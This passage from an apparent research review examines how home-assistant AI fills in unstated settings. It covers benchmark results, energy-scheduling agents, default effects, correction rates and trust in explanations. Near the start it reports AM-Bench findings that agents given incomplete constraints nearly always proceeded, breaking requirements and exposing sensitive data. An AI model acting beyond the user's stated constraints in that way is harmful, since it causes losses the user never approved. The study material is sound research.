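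For the dishwasher, undo works perfectly until 21:00. After that, the user can stop the machine, but it has already used some water, power and detergent. Other actions are harder to undo. Once a coffee machine has made the coffee, the user can't reverse it, and if an assistant unlocks the front door, it can lock it again, but somebody may already have walked in. When undoing recovers none of the loss, r equals L in the formula above, so the disclosure takes the user's attention and saves nothing. The assistant then has to ask the user to confirm the value before it acts.

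Software agents do not reliably make this distinction. *AM-Bench* (2026) removes different kinds of information from agents' tasks, including constraints on how they may do the work. When a constraint was missing, the agents nearly always carried on, failing to take a final action in only 2.9% of the runs examined. In one task, creating a storage bucket, 49 of 60 runs finished the job in a way that broke the requirements, and none succeeded. Missing constraints also led agents to expose sensitive data more often than any other kind of gap. An agent can later delete a bucket or change its settings, but this does not undo the exposure if someone has already read the data.

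The user can only partly undo an automation rule, because deleting it stops future runs but doesn't recover the money that past runs wasted. The assistant also discloses the peak hours only once, when it creates the rule, and they may become wrong months later. If it repeated the disclosure every evening, the user would soon ignore it. OpenAI's time limit suggests a better arrangement, in which the rule expires with the tariff and the assistant confirms the hours before renewing it.

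### How much to disclose

When Sasha prepared a home for visiting parents, it chose fourteen values. Reading them all aloud would take perhaps half a minute, and by the end the user would probably have forgotten the first few. A longer list raises d, the effort of listening, and lowers q, the chance that the user catches any particular mistake, so the one doubtful value may go unnoticed among thirteen good ones.

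People overlook mistakes even in short text they have to approve, as in the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI gives a similar reason for limiting confirmations, which is that asking about trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. An implicit disclosure is even easier to miss, since the user doesn't have to respond.

A written record alone doesn't solve the problem. In the engineering study, inspecting the agent's specification did not reliably reveal where it had invented a reading. An invented value can look as plausible as one from the brief, so a reader who sees only the finished list has little reason to question it. Marking the inferred values helps if there are few enough for the marks to stand out.

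The assistant should therefore use the same calculation as before to decide what to say aloud, and mention the values that are most likely to be wrong, would cause problems if they were, and are hard for the user to see. For the film request, it should mention the dishwasher's start time and the tariff it used to choose that time. It doesn't need to announce the brightness, and it can put the colour temperature in a list on the user's phone, with the previous setting and a button to restore it.

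## How often the filled-in value is right

To decide which values to mention, an assistant needs some idea of how often its guesses are wrong. Researchers have mostly measured this in simulated homes, where they can try hundreds of requests and check the devices afterwards. A test can check an assumed peak hour against the tariff, but it can check an assumed brightness only against the value its designers chose. The newest models in the tests below date from the first half of 2026, so none of the tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

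### Vague requests in a simulated home

SimuHome simulates each room's temperature, light level, humidity and air quality, recalculating them for every tenth of a second of simulated time. An air conditioner set to 25 °C therefore cools the room gradually, and two cool it faster than one. The model can look up devices and readings, send commands, and schedule commands for later. The simulator can then jump ahead to the results. The 17 types of device follow Matter, an industry standard for smart homes, so the model has to turn on an air conditioner before setting its temperature.

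The test has 600 episodes, each with a home, a request and a goal. There are six kinds of request, and each kind has 50 episodes with requests that the home can fulfil and 50 with requests that it can't, for example because the device doesn't exist or is already at its maximum.

Seo and colleagues grade explicit and vague requests differently. If the user asks for a fan speed of 40%, the fan must be set to exactly 40%. If the user says "It feels too sticky here in the living room", the humidity only has to fall, so turning on a dehumidifier passes whether the setting is low or high. The score for vague requests therefore measures whether the model picked a suitable device and changed the room's conditions in the right direction, but not whether anyone would like the result.

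The final version, which Seo and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers 18 models. The table gives three models' success rates on requests that the home could fulfil.

| Request | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the device and value | 84% | 76% | 86% |
| Vague | 44% | 60% | 80% |
| Act at a given time | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| Act when another device finishes | 46% | 60% | 72% |
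| Coordinate the timing of several devices | 34% | 46% | 56% |

GPT-5.1, from November 2025, was the newest model and did almost as well on vague requests as on explicit ones. But it took an average of 109 seconds per vague request and handled only half of the impossible vague requests correctly. In a typical mistake, GPT-4.1 turned on the living room heat pump when the user wanted a warmer kitchen, which had no heat pump. King and colleagues' raters had disliked pointless actions like this in Sasha's plans.

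Only 11% of GPT-4.1's failures on vague requests came from misreading the user's goal, while 71% came from operating the wrong device, sending a wrong command or skipping a required step. GPT-4.1 often gave lights a transition time of two or three seconds, although its instructions called for immediate changes. The simulator checked the brightness before the light had finished fading, so it recorded failures that few people at home would count as failures. When Seo and colleagues allowed three seconds for the change, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 44% to 62%.

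Scheduling is harder partly because the model gets no useful feedback. More than 40% of the successful explicit commands involved an invalid call that the model corrected after an error message. A scheduled command returns only a confirmation that it is on the schedule, and the model is not notified if the command later fails. Asking the model to review its own schedule barely helped. It recovered from at most 18.5% of its failures when one action had to wait for another device to finish, and from none when it had to coordinate several devices. When the system immediately reported that the scheduled commands had failed, the model recovered in 55% to 67% of cases. An automation rule in a real home has the same weakness, since there may be nobody watching when it first runs.

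### Exact answers to ambiguous requests

*SMH-Bench*, from June 2026, tests newer models and is stricter. It usually requires exact settings and fails a model that changes any unrelated device. Its 1,100 tasks are set in homes with up to 135 devices. The scores below come from the version in which the model starts with a list of rooms and devices and has to look up everything else, as a real assistant would.

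| Model | Ambiguous requests | Automation rules | Requests that depend on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 64.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.3% | 68.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 69.3% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.3% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.7% | 49.3% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72.0% | 21.3% | 57.0% |

Gemini scored 92% on ambiguous requests, but this is not the rate at which it guesses correctly, because some of the tasks reward it for asking instead of guessing. In one, the user says, "Use the oven to heat up my lunch." The model should ask how long, and when the user answers "five minutes", it should set the oven to reheat for 300 seconds. A model that chose three minutes without asking would fail, even though three minutes is a sensible time.

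In other tasks, the answer key is a guess. For "The room is too dark", the key requires two lights at 80% brightness and a curtain or blind fully open. GPT-5 wrote each request and a reference response, the designers ran that response in the simulator, and the resulting settings became the key. People then reviewed the tasks. A model may learn the intended settings by asking first. If it sets the lights to 70% without asking, it fails the check, although the user would probably be content with 70%.

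The memory tasks have a firmer basis. For "Time to sleep", the stored record shows that the user wants the air conditioner's target humidity at 50%, its indicator light off and its sleep mode on. It is fair to mark any other humidity wrong because the user has chosen one. Gemini's 86% only partly measures how well it applies preferences, since half of the tasks concern recent instructions, such as undoing a change the user has just made. The record in such a test is also always up to date. Xu, Wan and Xue point out in *DomusMind* that most evaluations reset the home after each episode, so they miss what happens as people's preferences change over months.

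The automation scores are low even though the users in the published examples state nearly everything. For example, the model has to turn "When the kitchen has had no movement for fifteen minutes" into a condition of more than 900 seconds and attach the right actions to it. Missing values make this harder. If a model guesses a missing setting correctly 80% of the time and independently writes the rest of the rule correctly 64% of the time, about 51% of its rules will be right.

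Accuracy also falls in larger homes. Gemini's average over all seven kinds of task dropped from 90% in small apartments to 79% in the home with 135 devices. A household with a dozen devices should therefore expect better results than the overall averages, and one with many more devices should expect worse.

### Why a brightness score has a ceiling

Neither grading method measures how often people would be happy with the brightness an assistant chooses. If lamps are at 80% and the user asks for dimmer light, SimuHome's rule for vague requests would accept 79%, which is too generous. If the answer key is 30%, an exact comparison would reject 29%, which is too strict. The score therefore depends heavily on which method is used.

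A better test would ask people what they would accept, but even then no model could score 100% without knowing who was watching. Suppose five people like their film lighting at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and each is happy with anything within ten percentage points. Settings of 20%, 30% and 40% each satisfy three of them, and no setting satisfies more, so a model that knew exactly what people in general like would be right 60% of the time. If the test accepted only 30%, a model that always chose 30% would score 100% and one that always chose 20% would score zero, even though both settings satisfy three people.

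A more capable model can reach this ceiling but can't exceed it without information about the user. A benchmark can still check much else about what the model did, such as whether the light became dimmer, whether the model changed the right lamp, and whether it followed a preference the user had stated.

### How stable the guesses are

Even a good guess may change from one week to the next. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. Each prompt stated ten of a task's requirements, and the researchers checked the model's texts against all 20.

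An unstated requirement counted as guessed if at least 98% of a model's texts met it. Three models from 2024 and early 2025 guessed 41.1% of the unstated requirements on average. They guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. The models still met many of the other requirements in some texts, but in too few to reach the 98% threshold. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt reduced the share of texts that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average.

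The guesses also depended on which other requirements the prompt stated. When the researchers varied these, the success rate for an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Model updates could cause larger drops, with the success rate falling by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. After one update in 2024, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to make its product descriptions easy to skim.

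These were texts, not device settings, and no one has shown that brightness varies by the same amount. Newer models probably guess more of the requirements too. o3-mini, the strongest of the three, guessed about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. But a better model doesn't remove the cause of the instability, which is that the prompt doesn't specify the value. After an update, an assistant that used to dim the lights to 30% may choose 20%, even though the household has changed nothing.

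Writing every preference into the prompt only partly solves the problem. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but GPT-4o followed each requirement only 85.0% of the time on average when the prompt contained 19. For a setting that matters to the household, it is safer to store the value and have ordinary code insert it, as with the electricity plan.

### What the wrong peak hours cost

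Unlike a wrong guess about brightness, a wrong guess about peak hours costs money. The following tariff is invented, but its prices and hours are similar to those in the real tariffs from earlier examples.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| 45 cents | Weekdays, 17:00 to 22:00 | Weekdays, 06:00 to 09:00 and 17:00 to 20:00 |
| 15 cents | Every day, 23:00 to 06:00 | Every day, 23:00 to 06:00 |
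| 25 cents | All other hours | All other hours |

Suppose the assistant believes that peak hours end at 21:00, as they do on many tariffs, and creates a rule that starts the dishwasher then. Each cycle uses one kilowatt-hour, nearly all of it in the first hour. The monthly loss is the sum, over all the days, of

energy used × (price paid − lowest price available)

In a summer month with 22 weekdays and 8 weekend days, the household pays 45 cents on each weekday and 25 cents on each weekend day, or $11.90 in total. Starting at 23:00 would have cost $4.50, so running at the wrong hours wastes $7.40. In a winter month, the rule avoids the peak but misses the night price, which wastes $3.00. The rule would pass in winter if the test checked only whether the machine ran outside peak hours.

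The same mistake about the tariff costs much more with an electric car. If the car needs ten kilowatt-hours every night and charges at seven kilowatts from 21:00, a summer month costs $105.80 instead of $45.00, a loss of about $61. It therefore makes sense to check the tariff hours before scheduling a car, even if one would accept the guess for a dishwasher.

The opposite error is also easy to make. If an assistant has learned that electricity is cheap in the early morning and starts the dishwasher at 06:00, the user pays the peak price on every winter weekday.

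### Agents that read the prices

An agent that can look up electricity prices does not need to guess when to run appliances. In *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System*, El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl (2025) built what they describe as the first home energy system in which a language model handles the whole process, from conversational request to schedule. The system fetched the next day's Austrian electricity prices in 15-minute steps and scheduled a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger. The researchers compared its schedules with the cheapest possible one, calculated by conventional optimisation.

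All three open models found the cheapest time to run a washing machine in all five runs, but only Llama 3.3 could reliably schedule all three appliances together. The models did worse when the researchers asked for the most expensive three hours of the day. On 15 October 2025 these were 06:30 to 09:30, so assuming an evening peak would have given the wrong answer. The models had access to the prices and a tool for adding them up, but none used the tool without guidance, and all 15 answers were wrong. When the researchers gave explicit instructions for using it, all 15 were right.

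*LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, Moses and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with Octopus Agile, a British tariff whose price changes every half hour. Five models scheduled the same three appliances on 12 days from April to June 2026. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the cheapest schedule every time when they could make structured tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it in 86% of runs, and its schedules never cost more than 4.4% above the minimum. The open model Qwen3-32B usually did well, but once produced a schedule that cost more than twice the minimum.

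The researchers then simulated seven consecutive days in a home with solar panels, giving the agents only the next day's prices each evening.

| How the household schedules its appliances | Electricity cost for the week |
|---|---|
| Starts everything at once | £72.13 |
| Starts each appliance in the cheapest half hour | £55.33 |
| Uses a timer set to midnight | £51.27 |
| Uses a language-model agent | £24.63 to £25.00 |
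| Follows the best possible schedule | £24.10 |

Charging the car on a midnight timer cost more than twice as much as using the prices to choose when to charge, though midnight is a reasonable guess for when power is cheap. On sunny days the Agile price often fell below zero around midday, so the supplier paid people to use electricity. Starting at the cheapest half hour worked even less well than the timer, because a car takes six hours to charge and the following hours may be expensive.

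The savings would be far smaller for someone who owns only a dishwasher, because the car used 44.4 of the 51.1 kilowatt-hours (87%) that the three appliances needed each day. One week in one simulated household is also weak evidence about a full year. But GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, came within 53 pence of the best possible result. For peak hours, a weak model with the price list is more useful than a strong model that relies on memory.

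A schedule that keeps costs low can still fail in other ways. Jonah and colleagues also tested the models with deadlines, power limits and impossible requests. GPT-4o-mini, which had done very well on price, exceeded the household's limit in every run of the power-limit test. Claude and Gemini correctly explained that the appliance had to finish by 06:30, then started it half an hour too late. The researchers therefore recommend that ordinary code check every schedule before any device starts. Such code can verify deadlines and power limits exactly because they are facts, but it can't determine whether a washing machine running at three in the morning will wake somebody. The study's cost calculation also ignored noise and comfort.

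### Whether a model notices a bad setting

Wrong values would matter less if the assistant noticed their effects and corrected them. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise that something is wrong in a home, using 4,400 records, half of them normal. Some records were snapshots of 62 devices at one moment, and others were sequences of events. In one faulty snapshot, the air conditioner was cooling while the heater was on. In one faulty sequence, the humidity kept falling while a humidifier was running.

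| Model | Faulty snapshots detected | False alarms on normal snapshots | Faulty sequences detected | False alarms on normal sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score on sequences, but only because it flagged almost all of them as faulty. Zou and colleagues ranked the models by F1, which combines the share of faults a model detects with the share of its flags that are correct. Gemini's F1 was 67.6%. A program that flagged every sequence would detect all the faults and be correct half the time, which gives an F1 of 66.7%.

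False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where faults are much rarer than in the test. If one snapshot in a hundred contained a fault, GPT-5, the most careful model in the table, would raise about eight false alarms for every real fault it found, and most people would switch the warnings off. All these models date from 2025, and later ones may well do better. Giving the models a few worked examples raised the average F1 by 9.8% on snapshots and 7.5% on sequences.

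Better fault detection would catch some bad guesses, such as turning on a heater while the air conditioner is running. It would probably miss a dishwasher wrongly set to start at 21:00 every evening, because nothing about the house would look abnormal.

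## How people react to settings they did not choose

People aren't annoyed by a wrong setting they don't notice, such as a dishwasher's start time. When they do notice a setting the assistant chose, their reaction depends partly on whether it was correct, but they sometimes forgive a wrong choice because they can see the reason for it, and some people dislike any choice the assistant makes without asking.

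### Acting out a day at home

*Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants* (Chiang, Chou and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 20 people in Taiwan acted out daily routines in a laboratory furnished as a living room. Participants were told that a home assistant would watch them through a ceiling camera, predict which appliance they wanted, and switch it on, but the researchers operated the appliances themselves.

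Each participant acted out 12 scenarios that combined a situation with a wish, such as waking up and wanting the light on. The "assistant" then switched on the right appliance too early or too late, or the wrong appliance. It announced some actions beforehand, some afterwards and some not at all. Many announcements included a confidence level, such as "20%" or "high".

When the assistant chose the wrong appliance, participants often accepted the mistake if they could see the reason for it or might have wanted that appliance anyway. One man said he would not mind if the television came on when he wanted the lights, because he might have turned on either. When the television came on instead of the air conditioner, he thought the assistant had predicted his next move. Another participant excused a mistake because the two remote controls lay side by side.

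This tolerance may not carry over fully to a real home. The participants' wishes were scripted, so when the assistant chose the wrong appliance, it didn't keep them from anything they really wanted. They were also 20 to 33 years old and comfortable with technology. The assistant chose only which appliance to switch on and when, so the study has no direct evidence on values such as brightness.

Participants generally wanted the assistant to ask permission or at least notify them. Their preference between the two depended on several things:

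- **The chance of a mistake.** Most wanted it to act without asking when its confidence was high, and to ask when its confidence was low or it was still learning.
- **Their wish for control.** A few disliked automatic actions in general. One called it "quite disrespectful" when the television came on without a question.
- **The cost of a mistake.** One participant wanted a question before the assistant turned on gas. The same person didn't mind an unwanted appliance when already walking towards its switch.
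- **The situation.** Mood, weather and the presence of children all mattered.

Horvitz's rule already weighs the chance of a mistake against its cost, but it leaves out the dislike some people have of an assistant acting unasked. Suppose this dislike costs such a person k. As before, p is the chance that the guess is right, L is the cost of a wrong guess, and c is the cost of a question. Acting is then better than asking only when

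(1 − p)L + k < c

If k is larger than c, the assistant should ask even when it is certain.

### How people tried to correct the assistant

Chiang and colleagues' participants thought of four ways to improve the assistant's predictions. Some wanted to configure it, for instance by raising its confidence level or setting how close they had to be to an appliance before it reacted. Some wanted to teach it by repeating a gesture and giving the same feedback. Others simplified the room, for example by moving the air conditioner's remote control away from the television's. The rest adapted their behavior to what they thought the assistant had learned. One participant who wanted the lights on gave them "an extra few stares", hoping to raise the assistant's confidence.

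A few participants made no effort, because they thought errors were the engineers' responsibility or that users couldn't fix them. Of the 11 participants who said how fast such an assistant should learn, nine expected it to know their routines within a week.

Someone who has learned to stare at a lamp no longer needs to correct the assistant, so its predictions would appear from its records to have improved. Chiang and colleagues warn that people who adapt this way and leave wrong actions uncorrected will probably distort the assistant's confidence in the long run.

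### Help on a button or a timer

People also differ in whether they want to ask for help themselves. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 66 people who solved sliding-block puzzles online. A third had no help. Another third could press a button to have a program make as many moves as they requested. The rest set a timer before each puzzle, and the program made a chosen number of moves whenever they had been idle for that long. Everyone started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents for each move the program made.

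People did similarly well on the puzzles with both kinds of help. The timer group rated the program's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 on average and the button group at 4.1, but with only 22 people in each group, this difference could be chance (p = 0.097). It became statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got, but not when they adjusted for the money left. These adjustments are questionable because the kind of help may affect how much of it people use.

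Three participants asked for features of the version they had not seen. Two people with the button wanted the program to step in by itself, one of them after a period without a decision, which is almost exactly what the timer did. One person with the timer would have preferred a button. Three comments are too few to show how common such wishes are, but participants who had no help were also divided. Ten of the 12 who planned their moves systematically said they would want help on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error said they would want it after failed attempts.

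An assistant will therefore disappoint some users if it always waits for instructions and different users if it always steps in. The timer is a mild form of stepping in, because users chose the delay and the number of moves in advance. It is like a user allowing the assistant to dim the lights by up to half whenever a film starts, rather than the assistant deciding to do so on its own.

### Whether silence means approval

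Most users never tell the assistant what they think of a setting. They change it or leave it alone. Field experiments on heating and electricity prices give good reasons to doubt that people like the settings they leave alone.

In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) randomly changed the default settings of office thermostats during a winter and recorded the settings employees chose over six weeks. When the default was 1 °C lower, the chosen setting was 0.38 °C lower on average, so employees reversed most of the change. The OECD working paper on the experiment attributes 65% of the drop, or about 0.25 °C, to the occupants' own behaviour. The rest presumably occurred because they could turn the thermostats up only so far. Employees who had adjusted their thermostats more before the experiment were less affected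 by the default.

*Nudgeable, to a Degree* (Nelson-Poteet, 2025) studied why people leave a thermostat alone. The experiment covered 566 dormitory rooms at the University of Delaware, where students could move the temperature setting up or down by up to 3 °F. Without telling the students, staff repeatedly reset the thermostats in most of the rooms to a default. By the fourth week, this default was 3 °F below the standard setting. The average setting in these rooms was then 2.8 to 2.9 °F below standard, compared with 1.7 °F in the rooms that staff left alone. In a third of all the rooms, students never touched the thermostat during the four weeks.

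Afterwards, 235 students, about a fifth of those invited, answered a survey about their own rooms.

| Answer | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Would adjust the temperature more often if it were easier | 82% |
| Consider other people's comfort when deciding whether to adjust it | 66% |
| See the default as the recommended temperature | 54% |
| Have used the thermostat but aren't sure it works | 37% |
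| Believe the thermostat does not work properly | 27% |
| Did not know how to adjust it | 24% |

Staff checked every room and found no broken thermostats. Some students had apparently stopped trying to change a setting because they thought it would make no difference.

But some of the students who kept the lower default probably did approve of it. Students in rooms where staff hadn't changed the setting chose temperatures below the standard, so many of those given the lower default may have liked it. The thermostat's record is the same for a student who likes a cool room and one who thinks the controls don't work.

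Electricity pricing provides even stronger evidence. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2017) analysed a trial by Sacramento's municipal utility in the summers of 2012 and 2013. On the time-of-use plan, a kilowatt-hour cost 27 cents from 16:00 to 19:00 on weekdays and slightly less than the standard price at other times. The utility invited one random group of households to join. It enrolled another group automatically but let them leave by phone or online.

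About 20% of the households invited to join the new plan did so. Of those enrolled automatically, more than 95% were still on it when the new prices began, and roughly 90% of those who had not moved house were still on it at the end of the second summer. The utility had assigned households to the two groups at random, so different preferences can't explain the gap. About three quarters of households kept whichever plan they were given, and keeping a plan therefore didn't necessarily mean preferring it.

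These passive households responded to the new prices, but less than the others. On ordinary weekdays, households that had chosen the plan cut their peak use by about 0.29 kilowatt-hours per hour, compared with an average of 0.11 among all households on the plan by default. In a later survey, about 85% of respondents who had chosen the plan showed that they understood its prices, compared with 60% of those enrolled automatically.

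People who stayed silent were not necessarily unhappy either. Almost 90% of survey respondents in both groups were satisfied with the plan, compared with 80% of respondents on the standard plan. Only about a quarter of the automatically enrolled households answered, so their figure may be too high. Fowlie and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that many people paid no attention to the original choice but later came to understand and like the plan. Ignoring the choice may even have been sensible, since a household that kept its habits would typically have gained or lost only about $15 over a summer.

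### What a correction rate measures

Suppose users change the brightness on 10% of film evenings. If people who like the setting leave it alone, the correction rate is

r = D × C

where D is the share of evenings on which someone dislikes the brightness, and C is the share of those evenings on which they change it. A rate of 10% could mean that users dislike the setting 10% of the time and always change it. It could also mean that they dislike it half the time and change it on one occasion in five. The correction rate is therefore only a minimum for how often people are dissatisfied.

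The chance that someone corrects a wrong setting (C) is probably high for a lamp. It may be close to zero for the start time of a dishwasher that runs while everyone is asleep, so a lack of corrections is almost no evidence that the time is right. The correction rate from Sasha's test home is also hard to apply elsewhere, because people at home may not bother to keep making corrections until the result is good enough.

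Users who give up on a device also stop correcting it, so the correction rate can fall without the assistant improving. *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 43 people who owned at least four smart devices and interviewed eight of them. In the survey, 65% said a device had failed to work as intended at least once, and 11% had given up entirely on a type of device. One interviewee stopped using a voice-controlled television for a long time because it kept misunderstanding commands.

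A developer can learn more by varying the setting, as the Sacramento utility did with its plans. The assistant could dim the lights to 20% for some randomly chosen households and 40% for others. If nine out of ten users in each group leave the lights alone, the developer knows that most people either tolerate both settings or don't bother to change them. Asking a small random sample of users would help tell these explanations apart.

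An assistant that treats silence as approval can also mistake its own guesses for the user's preferences. If it dims the lights to 30% on ten evenings and nobody objects, the setting looks like a firm habit in its log, although the user may never have thought about the number. The assistant should record whether the user stated a value, corrected it or left it alone.

### Who benefits from the default

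If three quarters of people keep the default, whoever sets it largely decides what happens, even though everyone can change it. In Sacramento, automatic enrolment reduced peak use on ordinary weekdays by 0.100 kilowatt-hours per hour for each household in the group, compared with 0.055 when the utility only invited people to join. Fowlie and colleagues estimated that, over ten years, a time-of-use programme with automatic enrolment would save the utility more than it cost, while one based on invitations would lose money. The utility later moved its customers to time-of-use prices, as *Do Time-of-Use Prices Deliver Energy Savings at the Right Time?* describes.

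The developer of a home assistant has similar influence over every setting that users do not specify. The developer has little reason to prefer one brightness level over another. But when a user asks for music or detergent without naming a service or a shop, the developer may earn more from some choices than from others. Even if few users complained, that would not show that the choice served them.

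### People who did not make the request

When one person asks for dim lights, everyone in the room gets them. In *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of family life and energy use, one mother asked of shared devices, "who should it listen to?" She thought the family first had to agree on things like what temperature was comfortable and whether children could choose it in their own rooms. Better sensors would not settle such questions. An air-conditioning schedule can fit a child's usual bedtime and still be wrong on a night when the child stays up.

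A compromise chosen by the assistant may please nobody. Suppose two people are watching a film together, and one likes the lights at 10% and the other at 50%. If each accepts anything within ten percentage points of their preference, no setting suits both. An assistant that averaged their past choices would set the lights to 30%, which suits neither.

The person who made the request can usually correct the result, but others may not be able to. Zaidi and colleagues mainly studied how owners switch between apps, voice commands and physical controls, but their interviews include two examples of shared control. One interviewee had created routines in a manufacturer's app, and the interviewee's wife could not change them because the app tied routines to a single account. Another household chose its system because the interviewee's partner wanted to keep everything under Alexa, and the interviewee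 didn't mind. Both accounts come from the owners, not from the people they live with.

A voice interface may serve some people better than others. In *You Can't Just Automate It*, an assistant responded more reliably to one family member than to another. If an assistant often fails to understand someone, that person's silence is especially weak evidence of approval. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a long-term study of privacy in smart homes, points out that occupants have unequal power and differ in how well they can notice monitoring or object to it. It recommends that devices let vulnerable occupants raise concerns and adjust settings. By the same reasoning, those occupants should be able to object to or change a temperature that someone else requested.

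Giving one person more control can take it away from another. In the design workshops for *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), a neurodivergent participant wanted to lock settings so a sister could not change them. Someone sensitive to bright light may have a good reason for such a lock, but the sister then has to live with the setting. Another participant wanted a slider for how much the assistant could plan before asking, which raises the question of whose slider applies in a shared room.

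It is unclear how much sharing a room changes people's behaviour. Two thirds of the students in Delaware said they considered other people's comfort, so some may have left an unpleasant temperature alone to avoid disturbing a roommate. But the OECD experiment found no evidence that people in shared offices adjusted their thermostats differently from people who worked alone.

Disclosure is also harder when several people are present. A guest sitting in the dark can't see a list of inferred values on the requester's phone. The guest could hear a spoken message, but one of Chiang and colleagues' participants preferred a phone or watch when others were nearby, so as not to disturb them. Another wanted the assistant to ask before turning on the television if children were in the room, because they might stop reading. A wall switch that always works would at least let a guest change the light without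 an account or a command.

### What annoys people

The field evidence is strongest on how people react to settings that differ too much from what they want. In the OECD offices, lowering the default by 1 °C reduced the chosen temperature more than lowering it by 2 °C did. Employees apparently accepted part of the small change but resisted the large one, though the result doesn't show how annoyed they were.

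In *Nudges for People Who Think*, Ostrovksy, Szollosi and Szanto asked participants to choose a hypothetical thermostat setting, with defaults that ranged from 14 °C to 32 °C. The participants' choices were not systematically related to the default. They relied mainly on comfort and cost, and many suspected a trick, especially when the default was extreme. Giving a reason for the default changed their choices very little. This does not contradict the field experiments, because these participants had to choose a setting, whereas people in an office or a home can do nothing.

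There is also evidence that pointless actions and constant requests for approval annoy people. King and colleagues' 20 raters disliked pointless actions, and people in the group-chat experiment felt less in control when they were asked for approval constantly than when they were asked occasionally.

The evidence on other causes comes mostly from interviews and written comments. Chiang and colleagues' participants were most dissatisfied when the assistant made a mistake after expressing high confidence, and they forgave mistakes more easily when it had expressed low confidence. Several disliked it when the assistant acted silently, and one did not realise that a beep had come from the air conditioner. Another complained about having to walk to an appliance to switch it off. These complaints are plausible, but they come from 20 young adults in a laboratory.

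In the puzzle study, five people with the button and three with the timer thought that some of the program's moves were random, pointless or unhelpful. One suspected it of choosing wrong moves on purpose. The program always calculated the shortest solution from the current position, but it never explained its moves, and several participants said they couldn't follow its reasoning. A home assistant could cause the same irritation if it delayed the dishwasher until 23:00 for a good reason but didn't explain it.

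## Whether being told about inferred values changes trust

A user who is told that power gets cheaper at 23:00 has less reason to find the dishwasher's delay pointless. An explanation can have three effects that are easy to confuse. The user may like the explanation because it is clear or pleasant. They may trust the assistant more and accept its choices more readily. Or their trust may become more warranted, meaning that they accept the values the assistant infers when these are right and reject them when they are wrong.

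A simple measure of warranted trust is

W = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

Someone who can always tell right values from wrong ones has a W of 1, while someone who accepts everything or rejects everything has a W of 0. Suppose users accept 80% of the peak hours an assistant assumes, whether the hours are right or wrong, and a fluent explanation raises acceptance to 95% in both cases. The users now trust the assistant more, but W is still 0, and more of them will pay extra for running the dishwasher at the wrong time.

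### Liking the explanation

*Automatic generation of explanations in autonomous systems* (Peña-Cáceres et al., 2025) measured how much people liked explanations. In the study, 118 people aged 16 to 69 read five scenes set in a smart home, each with an explanation from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, an early model. In one scene, the house is cold in the morning, and a speaker announces that the heating won't start because the living-room window is open. Participants rated the explanations on eight scales, such as one from confusing to clear.

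Of the ratings, 55.2% were positive, 22.9% neutral and 21.9% negative. People found the explanations more useful than pleasant. For usefulness, 66% of the ratings were positive, compared with only 40% for pleasantness, where 38% were negative. The lower pleasantness ratings may be partly due to badly timed announcements, as in one scene where the speakers interrupt a video call to report a grocery order.

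Every participant received explanations, so the ratings can't show whether people would have liked the home less without them. The scale closest to trust ran from doubtful to reliable, and 56% of its ratings were positive. But participants couldn't check whether the window was open, so they would presumably have given a false explanation the same rating. Peña-Cáceres et al. acknowledge that a language model can invent a plausible explanation and that they had no way to detect this.

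In a separate comparison, 30 evaluators rated different systems' explanations of the same events. The average clarity score was 3.1 out of 5 for GPT-3.5 with a minimal prompt and 4.4 for the specially trained model with a detailed prompt. A developer can therefore make explanations much more appealing without improving what the home does.

Usability ratings also do not measure trust. In *Context-dependent Explainable Daily Automations*, Gallo, Maenza and colleagues had 25 students use explanations to find problems between automation rules, such as when one rule opens the windows and so causes another to turn on the heating. The students rated a chatbot 78 out of 100 for usability and a visual dashboard 48.

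### Reading a plan and trusting it anyway

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured both felt trust and warranted trust. Its 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated tasks, including exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into a tool call. The plans were correct for three of the tasks and faulty for the other three.

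Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each tool call, some could do both, and some neither. For each task, they said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome and whether they trusted the execution. Trust was calibrated, as He and colleagues defined it, when someone trusted a good plan or result, or distrusted a bad one.

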